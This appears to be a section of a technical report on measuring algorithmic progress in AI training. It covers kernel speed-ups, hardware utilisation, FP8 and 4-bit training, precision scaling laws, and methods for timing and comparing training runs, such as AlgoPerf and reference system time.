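If attention takes 40% of a step and becomes three times as fast, the step takes 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.733 times as long as before, a speed-up of 1.36. Even if attention took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.67.

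This formula is useful for checking published claims. For GPT-2 medium, Dao and colleagues report a 5.7-fold speedup in attention and a threefold speedup in training over HuggingFace. Faster attention alone could explain the threefold speedup only if attention took about 81% of the HuggingFace run. That seems high, so some of the speedup probably came from other differences between the two programs.

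The seconds saved in separate parts of a step add up. If another 40% of the step also becomes three times as fast, the step takes 0.467 of its original time, a speed-up of 2.14. Multiplying the two separate speed-ups of 1.36 gives 1.86, which understates the total. In the previous section's FLOP experiments, multiplying gains measured one at a time overstated it.

The gap between a kernel and a full run is very clear in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests score the results. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication in the training of Gemini, Google's own language model, into smaller pieces. The kernel ran 23% faster, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. By the formula, the kernel took about 5% of training time. (If "23% faster" means that its running time fell by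 23%, the share was about 4%.)

A 1% saving is worth a lot of money in a run of that size, but it takes about 69 such savings to halve the training time. Google DeepMind also reports a gain of up to 32.5% in a FlashAttention kernel, without saying how much time this saved in the models that use it.

### Is there a ceiling?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that gains of this kind can't compound year after year. Utilisation can't go above 100% and a number format can't have less than one bit, so there is a limit to how much time engineers can save on a given chip and training set-up. Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and says he has never trained a language model, thinks optimisation could make a careless early implementation perhaps 20 times as efficient on a fixed set-up. Many months later, once the easy savings are gone, he would still expect a gain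 of about threefold. Small gains do continue. In one public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model quickly, upgrading PyTorch alone gave a 9% gain.

Byrnes also thinks most of this work just keeps utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters get larger. In his example, a company with 60% utilisation buys more chips, drops to 40% because of communication overhead, and then gets back to 60% with better code. He would class the recovery as part of the growth in compute, since counting it as an algorithmic gain too would count it twice.

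An earlier version of the post put the gain at up to 20-fold, and a commenter replied that the real figure was about twofold. The commenter listed the utilisation of five well-known training efforts, shown in the first five rows of this table. The last row shows the utilisation that Reflection, an American AI developer, reports for its first open model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Training effort | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
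|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (NVIDIA) | 2019 | One V100 | 30% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |
| Beam (Reflection) | 2026 | B300s | 18–21% |

The reply's figures differ by less than a factor of two over six years. The commenter says that a language model drafted most of the text, so there is reason for some caution about the figures, though the Llama 3.1 range matches the one from Wani and colleagues. The Megatron-LM figure is for a single chip, which loses no time waiting for others, so it probably makes 2019 utilisation look too high in a comparison with clusters. Llama 4's 39% is a share of the chip's BF16 peak and would be about half as large as a share of its FP8 peak.

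The method used to calculate utilisation can also change the figure by several percentage points. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* uses the PaLM paper's method, which divides the measured token rate by the highest possible rate. That maximum is the chip's peak FLOP rate divided by the FLOP per token. The FLOP per token are the usual 6 × parameters plus 12 × layers × width × context length for attention. For example, a hypothetical model might have 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens. An H100 could process at most 16,250 tokens per second with this model, so a measured 6,500 means 40% utilisation. Leaving out the attention term would give 32% for the same run.

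Beam's figure is the hardest to reconcile with steady utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady running in the main training phase and 18% averaged over all the steps. Utilisation was 13.7% in a later phase that extended the context to a million tokens. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which each token uses 23.4 billion, and sending tokens to different experts adds communication. This communication can't be the whole explanation for the low utilisation, because Llama 4 is also a mixture-of-experts model.

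Much of the difference comes from the chip. The B300's BF16 peak is 2,250 teraFLOP/s, so 21% of it is about 470 teraFLOP/s per chip, more than the roughly 375 to 425 that Llama 3.1 got from each H100. The B300's peak is more than double the H100's, but Reflection's achieved speed was only slightly higher. Low utilisation still increases chip time. By the 6ND formula, Beam's main training phase, on 23.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3e24 FLOP. That takes 2.3 million chip-hours at 18% utilisation, against about 1 million at 40%.

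Byrnes and the commenter are mostly answering different questions. A 20-fold gain from utilisation alone would require starting at 5% or less, which a rough first program on new hardware could easily do. The published runs come from experienced teams that were already well past that stage. For a team at 40%, reaching 75%, the highest value Epoch AI measured, would cut the time by a factor of 1.9.

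After the exchange, Byrnes accepted that utilisation had stayed roughly constant and revised his post. He also applied his view to nanochat, a 2025 program that matches GPT-2's performance at about 1/600 of the cost. He guessed that optimizations account for a factor of 2.5, or about 14% a year over seven years.

For estimates of progress at the frontier, the evidence supports the commenter's smaller figure. Even if the rise in utilisation from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024 were a real trend, it would add only 13% a year to a FLOP-based rate, compared with the 2.7-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. On a fixed chip the gain could be much larger, but only for a few years and only relative to software that nobody had optimized.

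### Larger models and longer contexts

This work could bring a large benefit even where utilisation changes little, because much of it makes runs possible that engineers otherwise couldn't attempt. The clearest example is memory. The table of attention scores grows with the square of the context length. At 65,536 tokens and 16 heads, the table for a single text would take 137 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, more than an A100 has. FlashAttention's memory use grows only in proportion to the context length, and Dao and colleagues ran it at 65,536 tokens on one A100 with 40 gigabytes.

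They also used FlashAttention on Path-X, a test in which a model reads an image one pixel at a time, as 16,384 tokens, and must decide whether a path joins two points. Earlier transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than chance. A transformer with FlashAttention reached 61.4% accuracy. The efficiency gain on this test has no meaningful value in any unit, because no earlier transformer reached that accuracy.

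Developers can also use the time they save to train a better model. GPT-2 small with FlashAttention and a context of 4,096 tokens trained in 3.6 days, against 4.7 days for Megatron-LM with 1,024 tokens. It also had a lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at 17.5 against 18.2. Counting the attention part of the formula in full, each token took about 40% more FLOP, so the run with the longer context used more FLOP but less time. In a PyTorch test, the memory that FlashAttention freed let nanoGPT train on 39 texts at a time instead of 24, and it had a lower error after an hour of training.

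Byrnes puts methods that allow long contexts in a separate category. He writes that the original transformer could in principle handle a context of any length, but beyond a fairly short one its memory demands would have pushed utilisation close to zero. A 2019 method called multi-query attention cut those demands with some loss of quality, most of which later designs recovered. He considers these methods very important but doesn't know how to quantify them.

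Cluster size raises the same difficulty. Meta went from about 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1 to 32,000 for Llama 4, and utilisation stayed close to 40%, so the FLOP per second delivered roughly doubled, from about 6.3e18 to 1.2e19. As with the invented run on sixteen H100s, only the elapsed time shows the improvement. If utilisation had halved when the cluster doubled, the extra 16,000 chips would not have increased the FLOP per second delivered.

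## Low-precision arithmetic: less time under the same count

A chip's peak rate depends on the number format, so engineers can also shorten a run by storing each number in fewer bits. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The nominal FLOP count stays the same because its formula has no term for the format.

### What the bits hold

A floating-point number has one sign bit, several exponent bits that set its rough size, and mantissa bits that hold its digits. FP32, the traditional 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16 keeps the 8 exponent bits but has only 7 mantissa bits, so it covers the same range of sizes with two or three decimal digits of precision instead of seven. The two common versions of FP8 are E4M3, with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and E5M2, which moves one bit from the mantissa to the exponent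 for a wider range.

With 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, a 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. The software therefore divides each group of numbers by a shared scale before rounding them, and multiplies by it afterwards. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes NVIDIA's 4-bit format, in which every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale and the whole matrix shares a 32-bit scale. This brings the average to about 4.5 bits per number.

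If the largest number in a group is 0.30, a scale of 0.05 turns it into 6, the highest value available. In the same group, 0.12 becomes 2.4, rounds to 2, and is scaled back to 0.10, while 0.01 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. One large number can therefore make small ones that share its scale round to zero, which is why NVFP4 uses groups of 16, while an earlier 4-bit format, MXFP4, uses groups of 32.

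Shorter numbers save time because the same memory bandwidth carries more of them and the multiplying circuits can be smaller. The size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of mantissa digits. Counting the leading 1 that the formats don't store, a BF16 multiplication is 8 by 8 binary digits and an E4M3 multiplication is 4 by 4, which takes about a quarter of the circuitry. In practice, halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's peak rate rather than quadrupling it, because the chip still adds up the products in FP32.

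### Peak rates by format

NVIDIA introduced FP8 arithmetic with its Hopper chips, such as the H100, and 4-bit arithmetic with the later Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300. This table gives their peak rates in petaFLOP/s (1e15 operations per second), mostly from NVIDIA's comparison of the three. The BF16 rates for the Blackwell chips are half their FP8 rates.

| Chip | BF16, dense | FP8, dense | FP8, with sparsity | 4-bit, dense | 4-bit, with sparsity |
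|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| B200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

The B300 is no faster than the B200 in BF16 or FP8, but its dense 4-bit rate (the rate without sparsity) is 50% higher.

Data sheets don't always make clear whether a rate assumes sparsity. For a server with eight B300s, NVIDIA lists 4-bit rates of 144 petaFLOP/s with sparsity and 108 dense, or 18 and 13.5 per chip. These are 10% below the rates in the table, which match a version of the chip for larger systems. The same sheet lists a single FP8 rate of 72, or 9 per chip, without a readable label. It must be the rate with sparsity, since the dense rate per chip is about 4.5, twice the BF16 peak of 2.25.

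Research papers can also misstate peak rates. *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov et al., 2025), a paper on 4-bit training, gives the B200 a dense 4-bit rate of 18 petaFLOP/s. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives the B300 a rate of 13.5 petaFLOP/s and describes that as 1.5 times the B200's, which implies 9 for the B200. The 18 is probably the rate with sparsity, in which case using it to calculate utilisation would give half the correct figure.

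### How much faster training gets

Measured gains from FP8 are well below the theoretical 100% gain in peak rate. Engineers at IBM and Meta tested FP8 on clusters of 128 to 512 H100s (Trong, Karve and colleagues, 2024, *Supercharging Training using float8 and FSDP2*). They processed 18% more tokens per second than with BF16 for a model with 1.8 billion parameters, 28% more for 8 billion, and 50% more for 70 billion. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the gain was 52% in one set-up and 43% on 512 chips.

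The speed-up formula from the previous section accounts for much of the difference. If the matrix multiplications became exactly twice as fast, a 50% gain means they took two-thirds of the BF16 training step, and a 28% gain means they took 44%. The rest of the step, including attention, which these engineers left in BF16, ran no faster. Sending the model's weights between chips in FP8 added about 5%.

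FP8 gave a smaller speedup on the newer B200. PyTorch's *Accelerating 2K scale pre-training up to 1.28x with TorchAO, MXFP8 and TorchTitan* reports a speedup of 22% to 28% for a 70-billion-parameter model on up to 1,856 B200s. The software and settings were different, so the comparison with the H100 is loose. One possible reason for the smaller speedup is that the B200 does BF16 multiplications much faster than the H100, so these multiplications may take up less of each training step, leaving less time for FP8 to save.

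The most detailed timings for 4-bit training come from NVIDIA's *How to Optimize Transformer-Based Models for Low-Precision Training*, which times the matrix multiplications of a 15-billion-parameter protein model on the company's own B300 chip.

| Format, compared with BF16 | Gain in peak rate | NVIDIA's measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, including conversion | 2× | 1.54× to 1.74× |
| 4-bit, including conversion | 6× | 2.69× |
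| 4-bit, kernel alone | 6× | 4.01× |

Conversion turns 16-bit numbers into 4-bit ones. With a 2.69× speedup, the multiplications take 37% as long as in BF16, and the kernel alone would take 25%. Conversion therefore takes about a third of the 4-bit time.

That work includes finding the scales, rounding, and applying a Hadamard transform, which mixes each group of numbers so that one large value spreads across the group instead of wiping out its neighbours. The software also rounds some numbers at random. For example, 2.4 becomes 2 in 60% of cases and 3 in 40%, so the result is right on average. Ordinary rounding would always give 2, and the errors could build up over a long run. The nominal FLOP count includes none of this work.

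NVIDIA's figures don't cover a whole training run. If matrix multiplications took 80% of a BF16 step, making them 2.69 times as fast would make the whole step 2.0 times as fast. NVIDIA also warns that its software can fall back to FP8 or BF16 without notice when it lacks a 4-bit kernel, so a run's settings don't prove which format the chip used.

Castro and colleagues wrote their own 4-bit kernels for the RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell chip. They measured the linear layers of a transformer block running up to 1.8 times as fast as in FP8 and 2.6 times as fast as in BF16. Their speedup over BF16 is close to NVIDIA's, though the chip and the model are different.

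### The cost in quality

Training in FP8 appears to reduce model quality only slightly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used it to train DeepSeek-V3, and Castro and colleagues credit it with part of that model's efficiency. According to PyTorch, DeepSeek used one scaling factor for every 128 inputs and one for each 128 × 128 block of weights. Trong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in both FP8 and BF16, on a trillion tokens each time, and its average test score was 0.59 in FP8 and 0.60 in BF16. The BF16 run used half the batch size of the FP8 run, so the difference may not come from the format.

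The 4-bit results show a larger drop in accuracy. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, and again in FP8 for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were nearly identical, at 62.58% for NVFP4 and 62.62% for FP8, but the average coding score was 56.7% for NVFP4 and 59.5% for FP8. NVIDIA suspects noise in the coding tests. The paper is about accuracy and gives no training times.

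NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run, which trained a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate the effect on loss without repeating the run in BF16, NVIDIA copied the model at three points, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. The average gap was below 0.4%. This may understate how much NVFP4 raises the loss, because a copy switched to BF16 after trillions of tokens of 4-bit training may not catch up fully with a model that used BF16 from the start.

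In both models, NVIDIA kept roughly 15% of the layers in higher precision, mostly at the end of the network, along with parts such as the embeddings. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, show why. With every layer in 4-bit, their 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% in BF16, it finished a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a BF16 run. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model finished within 0.81%.

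An efficiency estimate holds performance fixed, so it has to include the extra training needed to close even a small gap in loss. If ten times as much FLOP lowers the loss by 10%, closing a 0.4% gap takes about 9% more FLOP, a 1% gap 24%, and a 1.5% gap 38%. By NVIDIA's timings, 4-bit multiplications on the B300 are about 1.55 times as fast as the fastest FP8 ones. If 4-bit training needed 38% more FLOP than FP8, it would save only about 11% of the time on multiplications, and a smaller share of the time for a whole run.

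### Scaling laws for precision

Researchers have tried to predict this cost from small experiments. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at 3 to 16 bits, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters. They fitted the same kind of error formula as Ho and colleagues, with one change. They replaced the parameter count N with a smaller effective count that depends on the number of bits, P:

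effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term is cubed because the weights, the activations and the attention values are all rounded, and each rounding reduces the effective size. The loss of accuracy is slight at 16 bits and grows quickly as P falls.

Kumar and colleagues then looked for the way to reach a given loss with the least compute, assuming that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its number of bits. The best precision was 7 to 8 bits. Going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large. Trained on the same data, a 4-bit model four times the size of a 16-bit model uses the same bit-weighted compute but four times the nominal FLOP.

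In Castro and colleagues' own law, low precision in the forward pass acts like a loss of parameters, and low precision in the backward pass acts like a loss of training data. Relative to an FP8 baseline, their 4-bit method had an effective parameter count of 64% of the real one and an effective amount of data of 94%. Matching an FP8 model would therefore take 1/0.64 = 1.56 times the parameters and 1/0.94 = 1.06 times the tokens, or about 1.66 times the FLOP. At 1.8 times the speed, the larger run would finish in 92% of the time. Efficiency would appear to fall by 40% if measured in FLOP and rise by 8% if measured in time.

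The number of extra FLOP needed depends heavily on the method as well as on the number of bits. In the same tests, an earlier 4-bit method, LUQ-INT4, kept only 50% of the effective parameters and 15% of the effective data. It would need about 13 times the FLOP of FP8, far more than any speed-up could offset. The improvement from 13 times to 1.66 times is algorithmic progress, which a FLOP count can measure only if the comparison holds the format at 4 bits.

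These numbers come from models with 30 million parameters, and small tests of 4-bit training can mislead. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their methods didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also models lower precision as a loss of effective parameters, with diminishing returns from extra bits. The theory is at an early stage, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes current understanding as mostly empirical. For large runs, NVIDIA's measured gaps are better evidence than extrapolating from the small models, even though NVIDIA sells the chips.

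### Which peak rate, and which operations

Low precision complicates utilisation because a chip has a different peak rate for each format. In the FP8 test of a 70-billion-parameter model, each H100 processed 1,430 tokens per second. At 6 × 70 billion FLOP per token, ignoring attention, that is about 600 teraFLOP/s. In BF16, the same model reached 956 tokens per second, or about 400 teraFLOP/s.

| Run | Speed (teraFLOP/s) | Share of BF16 peak (989) | Share of FP8 peak (1,979) |
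|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 402 | 41% | – |
| FP8 | 601 | 61% | 30% |

Utilisation rose from 41% to 61% if the divisor is the BF16 peak throughout, and fell from 41% to 30% if it is the peak for each format. The first comparison measures the gain in work per chip-hour, and the second measures how much FP8 capacity went unused. Because some work stayed in BF16, the true ceiling was lower than the FP8 peak. If 90% of the FLOP were in FP8, the ceiling would be 1 ÷ (0.9/1,979 + 0.1/989), or about 1,800 teraFLOP/s, and utilisation would be 33%.

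The choice also affects estimates of FLOP from chip-hours. Suppose a developer trains this model with 1e24 FLOP, which takes about 462,000 chip-hours at the measured speed. An analyst who assumes 40% of the BF16 peak will infer 6.6e23 FLOP, and one who assumes 40% of the FP8 peak will infer 1.3e24. Both estimates are off by more than 30%, which is outside the tolerance the European Commission allows developers.

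Another option is to weight each operation by its number of bits. Kumar and colleagues use:

bit-weighted cost = 6 × parameters × tokens × (bits ÷ 16)

By this measure, an FP8 operation counts as half a BF16 operation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* took about 6.6e24 nominal FLOP, counting only the active parameters. If 85% of that work was in 4 bits and 15% in 16 bits, the average precision was 5.8 bits and the bit-weighted total was 2.4e24. The real total is somewhat higher because NVIDIA also kept other parts of the network in higher precision.

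Bit-weighting gives a rough idea of how the number format affects running time when no timings are available, but it ignores differences between chips. It counts an FP8 operation as half a BF16 operation, but measured training speed-ups were between 1.2-fold and 1.5-fold. It gives 4-bit arithmetic a fourfold advantage over BF16 on every chip, although the B300's peak 4-bit rate is six times its BF16 rate. It would also show a saving from FP8 on an A100, which has no FP8 circuits and so can't deliver it. Where chip-hours on a named chip are available, they measure the time saved better.

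### Chip designers or software authors?

Low precision speeds up training only with both new circuits and new software. Besides FP8 circuits, Trong and colleagues needed FP8 versions of the main operations, a distributed training system that could use them, and a way to send FP8 weights between chips. PyTorch's libraries had only recently gained the last two when the team published its results in November 2024. For 4-bit training, Castro and colleagues say that a direct implementation of their method would be slower than ordinary 16-bit training. Their kernels made it faster by combining the transform, scaling and rounding into one program, the kind of fusion described in the previous section.

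When the chip stays the same, it makes sense to credit the gain to software. Across chip generations, the split between software and hardware depends on which peak rate the analyst uses to measure hardware progress. Suppose a team moves from A100s running BF16 at 40% utilisation, or 125 teraFLOP/s per chip, to H100s running FP8 at the 601 teraFLOP/s measured above. Each H100 does 4.8 times as many operations per second as each A100 did.

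If the analyst uses BF16 peaks, hardware accounts for a factor of 3.17 and software for 1.52. With the highest peak rate available on each chip, hardware accounts for 6.34 and software for 0.76, a decline. Either pair multiplies to 4.8. Combining the second hardware figure with the first software figure gives 9.6, because the doubling of the peak rate from BF16 to FP8 is then counted twice.

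## Timing runs so that they can be compared

Training time depends on the chip, kernels, number format and utilisation as well as the method. Comparing two training times therefore shows the difference between methods only if the rest of the set-up is the same. Published times rarely meet that condition, because each team trains on its own machines with its own software. Researchers can either rerun every method on one machine or convert each published time to the time the run would have taken on that machine.

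### What to fix and what to count

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes a detailed procedure for rerunning training algorithms so that their times can be compared. Its benchmark, AlgoPerf, times them on the same models and data. A training algorithm here means everything that decides how the parameters change during training, such as the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the choice of examples. Every official timing uses the same type of server, with eight 16-gigabyte V100 GPUs, fixed versions of PyTorch or JAX (Google's neural network library), and no other demanding program running. Entrants can tune their methods on other hardware, because tuning only compares different settings of one method.

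The clock stops when a model reaches a target on data it did not train on. To set the target for each task, Dahl and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings for each of four standard optimizers, picked the best combination, and retrained with it 20 times from different random starting points. The target is the median of the best errors from those runs, so that one lucky run can't set a target that nobody can reach again. Entrants get a third more time than the target-setting runs had.

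An analyst then has to decide which activities to time. AlgoPerf times the training algorithm's data selection and parameter updates, but stops the clock for periodic tests of the model. The time includes compilation, which happens during the first updates. Ten minutes of compilation adds 17% to a one-hour run but only 0.1% to a one-week run, so compilation time belongs in the total for a run that someone carried out, but not in a time per step used to estimate the duration of a longer run.

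Whether the clock runs while the chip waits for data also matters. Data echoing, a technique that Dahl and colleagues mention, reuses examples already on the chip while new ones load, so it would show no benefit if the clock stopped during the wait.

Repeating runs matters most when methods only just reach the target. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first AlgoPerf competition, in which the score on each task was the median of five repeats. On ResNet-50, three methods reached the target in at least one repeat but failed in most. With a single run, any of them might have received a good time by luck. Kasimbeg and colleagues concluded that three repeats would be enough, which would cut the computing by 40%.

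Reports should give chip-hours next to elapsed time, because elapsed time leaves out the extra compute used when tuning runs in parallel. In one part of the competition, entrants trained with five settings at once, on five machines, and kept the fastest. In another part they had one machine and no separate tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer that needs no learning-rate schedule, won the second part. On the seven tasks that both could train, it took 10% less time than the baseline from the first part. If all five of the baseline's machines ran until one of them reached the target, Schedule-Free AdamW used 18% as many chip-hours. The organisers used about 49,240 hours on eight-GPU servers, or nearly 394,000 V100-hours, to score all the entries.

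### Reference System Time

Few research groups can reserve identical machines for every run. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, proposed converting the time instead:

reference system time = number of iterations × time per iteration on the reference machine

The researcher times 1,000 training steps, or iterations, on a named machine with named software versions, takes the average, and runs the full training wherever chips are available. Kaddour and colleagues used an RTX 3090, a consumer chip, as the reference for BERT and an A100 for T5, another early language model. If a baseline takes 0.5 seconds per step on the reference machine and a new method takes 0.6, a 24-hour budget allows the baseline 172,800 steps and the new method 144,000, however long either run actually takes.

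The learning rate schedule has to follow the same budget, because models usually reach their best performance only after the learning rate has fallen almost to zero. Suppose two methods train for 100,000 steps, with schedules that end at the last step, and the new method finishes in 20 hours while the baseline needs 25. At hour 20 the baseline's learning rate is still too high, so its error is worse than it would be with a schedule that ended then. Comparing the two at that point will show a speed-up that may not exist. Kaddour and colleagues found this mistake in several of the papers whose methods they tested.

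Most of the claimed gains disappeared when schedules were tied to reference system time. The paper introducing the optimizer Sophia had reported that it was twice as fast as AdamW in steps, compute and time. With a 24-hour budget, BERT models trained with Sophia averaged 72.3 on GLUE, a set of language tests, compared with 77.9 for those trained with AdamW. Sophia showed no speed-up on validation error even when Kaddour and colleagues left its extra calculations out of the budget.

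Layer stacking, which starts with a shallow model and deepens it by copying its layers, did help on short budgets. These are T5's scores on a test of following written instructions:

| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |

Layer stacking reached a score of 38.9 in 6 hours, and the baseline needed between 12 and 24 hours to match it, so layer stacking was two to four times faster. At a target of 39.5 it shows no gain, because it never reached that score. An efficiency ratio measured in time therefore depends on the target as much as one measured in FLOP does.

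Reference system time could also greatly reduce the computing needed for historical comparisons. If an old paper gives the number of steps to a target, an analyst with working code only has to time 1,000 steps, which takes about eight minutes at half a second each. The result still depends on the choice of reference machine. A method that relies on FP8 would gain nothing if the reference were an A100, and an old method would keep a batch size that its developers chose for a smaller chip.

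### How much the surrounding software matters

AlgoPerf's rules bar entrants from adding faster kernels or new compiler features, because any other entrant could benefit from them. A gain like FlashAttention's therefore wouldn't count. But the measured time does include an optimizer's own calculations.

Distributed Shampoo, an optimizer that, like Muon, works on whole matrices instead of one parameter at a time, won the part with tuning. Kasimbeg and colleagues report that it trained in about 28% less time than a well-tuned variant of Adam, a 1.39-fold speed-up. Schedule-Free AdamW reduced training time by 8% against its own baseline.

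These averages treat a method that missed a target as if it had reached it just after the time limit, which makes unreliable methods look better than they are. One entrant had the third-best average speed-up despite getting a valid time on only four of the eight tasks. AlgoPerf's official score instead gives a method credit for each task on which its time is close to the fastest.

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, ran a new edition of the competition on four A100s and added a language model to the tasks. They included Schedule-Free AdamW in both PyTorch and JAX. With the same batch size on the same chips, a ResNet-50 step took about 2.4 times as long in PyTorch as in JAX, while a step of DeepSpeech, a speech-recognition model, took less than a fifth as long. The DeepSpeech gap arose partly because the organisers had turned off JAX's fastest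 LSTM kernel due to a bug. They had not yet explained the ResNet-50 gap. Both gaps are much larger than the 1.39-fold gain from the best optimizer in the first competition, so anyone comparing a PyTorch time with a JAX time could easily mistake a software difference for an algorithmic one.

### Software gains on the same chip

An analyst may also want to measure software gains. MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark from MLCommons (which also runs AlgoPerf), allows this because companies submit new results in successive rounds. The analyst can pick entries from two rounds that use the same model, target, and type and number of chips. The ratio of their times is the gain from better software and tuning.

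While preparing the first competition, AlgoPerf's organisers estimated how long an AdamW baseline would take on their V100 server, then upgraded the libraries and the GPU driver, improved the code, and estimated it again. The times below are in minutes, projected from the first 20% of each run. The last row gives the total for all eight tasks.

| Task | PyTorch, before | PyTorch, after | JAX, before | JAX, after |
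|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 213 | 122 | 127 | 136 |
| Speech recognition (Conformer) | 1,755 | 1,407 | 1,689 | 1,445 |
| Predicting molecular properties | 398 | 445 | 306 | 399 |
| All eight tasks | 7,164 | 6,284 | 6,458 | 6,223 |

PyTorch became 1.14 times as fast overall and JAX 1.04 times. Much of PyTorch's gain came from moving to version 2.0 and compiling the model and the loss function. The change in speed varied widely between tasks, and molecular prediction became slower in both libraries. Click prediction in PyTorch became 1.75 times as fast with the same optimizer on the same chips. Someone who timed an old optimizer before the upgrade and a new one after it would have wrongly credited the new optimizer with that gain.

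### Old methods on new machines

Running every method on the same current hardware and software removes these differences, but it favours recent methods because developers choose batch sizes, model shapes and number formats to suit the chips they have. A batch that filled a 16-gigabyte V100 leaves most of a 40-gigabyte A100 empty. Dahl and colleagues expected to rerun old AlgoPerf entries on newer servers, and they call the times at the old batch sizes a "pessimistic bound".

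Neglected tuning has the same effect. MLPerf Training adopted an optimizer called LARS for ResNet-50 after the developers of LARS argued that very large batches required it. Dahl and colleagues recount that other researchers later retuned an older optimizer and got similar speeds with batches of up to 32,768 images.

One remedy is to run old and new software on both old and new hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for programs that solve the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They took the idea from a thought experiment about solvers for mixed-integer linear programming, a kind of optimization problem.

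The experiment used three old solvers, from 1996 to 2003, and three new ones, from 2016 to 2019. The old computer was a 1999 Pentium III running at 467 megahertz, and the new one was a 2019 server. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved by each group of three solvers, with the range in brackets.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
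|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 (37–73) | 80 (71–93) |
| New solvers | 94 (77–106) | 191 (188–195) |

The new solvers handled 1.8 times as many problems as the old ones on the 1999 computer and 2.4 times as many on the 2019 computer. The measured gain from the same twenty years of algorithmic progress is a third larger on the newer machine. The hardware gain also depends on the software. It was 1.5-fold with the old solvers and 2.0-fold with the new ones.

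The ranking of the solvers also changed. Siege, from 2003, was the worst of the old solvers on the 1999 computer and the best of them on the 2019 one. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one.

The total gain is 3.6-fold, and an analyst can split it between algorithms and hardware as either 1.8 × 2.0 or 2.4 × 1.5. Multiplying the larger figure for each gives 4.9, which counts part of the gain twice. When there is no reason to prefer either split, the geometric means are a reasonable compromise, at 2.1 for algorithms and 1.8 for hardware.

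The experiment is more useful as a model of design than for its numbers. The table gives the number of problems solved within a time limit, which is not a speed, so it provides no efficiency ratio of the kind this field uses. The best new solver solved 195 of the 200 problems on the 2019 computer, so the new solvers had almost no room to score higher there. Fichte and colleagues avoided instances that were too large for the old machine and left out parallel solvers. They also had to edit some of the old source code before it would compile, and one well-known solver, BerkMin, would not run at all.

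For neural networks, the same table would need an old and a new recipe, each timed on an old and a new chip. If the number of steps to the target is known for each recipe, each of the four measurements would take only about 1,000 steps with reference system time. Some cells might stay empty, because a recent model may not fit in a V100's memory. Retuning the batch size for each chip would make the comparison fairer, but it changes the number of steps to the target, so the analyst would have to repeat the full runs.

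### Speeding up a fixed program

Some timings that resemble measurements of algorithmic progress instead measure how well an AI model can speed up code. Anthropic tests its Claude models by asking them to make a piece of training code run faster. The score is the code's speed after the model's changes divided by its speed before them. Claude Opus 4 scored about 3 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview scored about 52 in April 2026. Each test uses the same task with a different model.

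The AI's speed-up rose 17-fold in eleven months, from 3-fold to 52-fold, but this is an improvement in the AI's engineering, not in the best available way to train a model. Suppose the starting program takes 100 minutes and expert engineers already know how to do the same job in 2. A 3-fold speed-up would cut the time to 33 minutes, and a 52-fold speed-up would cut it to 1.92 minutes, which is only 4% less than the best time already known.

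The ratio also depends on how slow the starting program was. Byrnes's guess of a 20-fold gain over a careless first implementation suggests that this effect can be large. A time-based estimate of progress needs each year's best software as its baseline, while this test needs a baseline that never changes.

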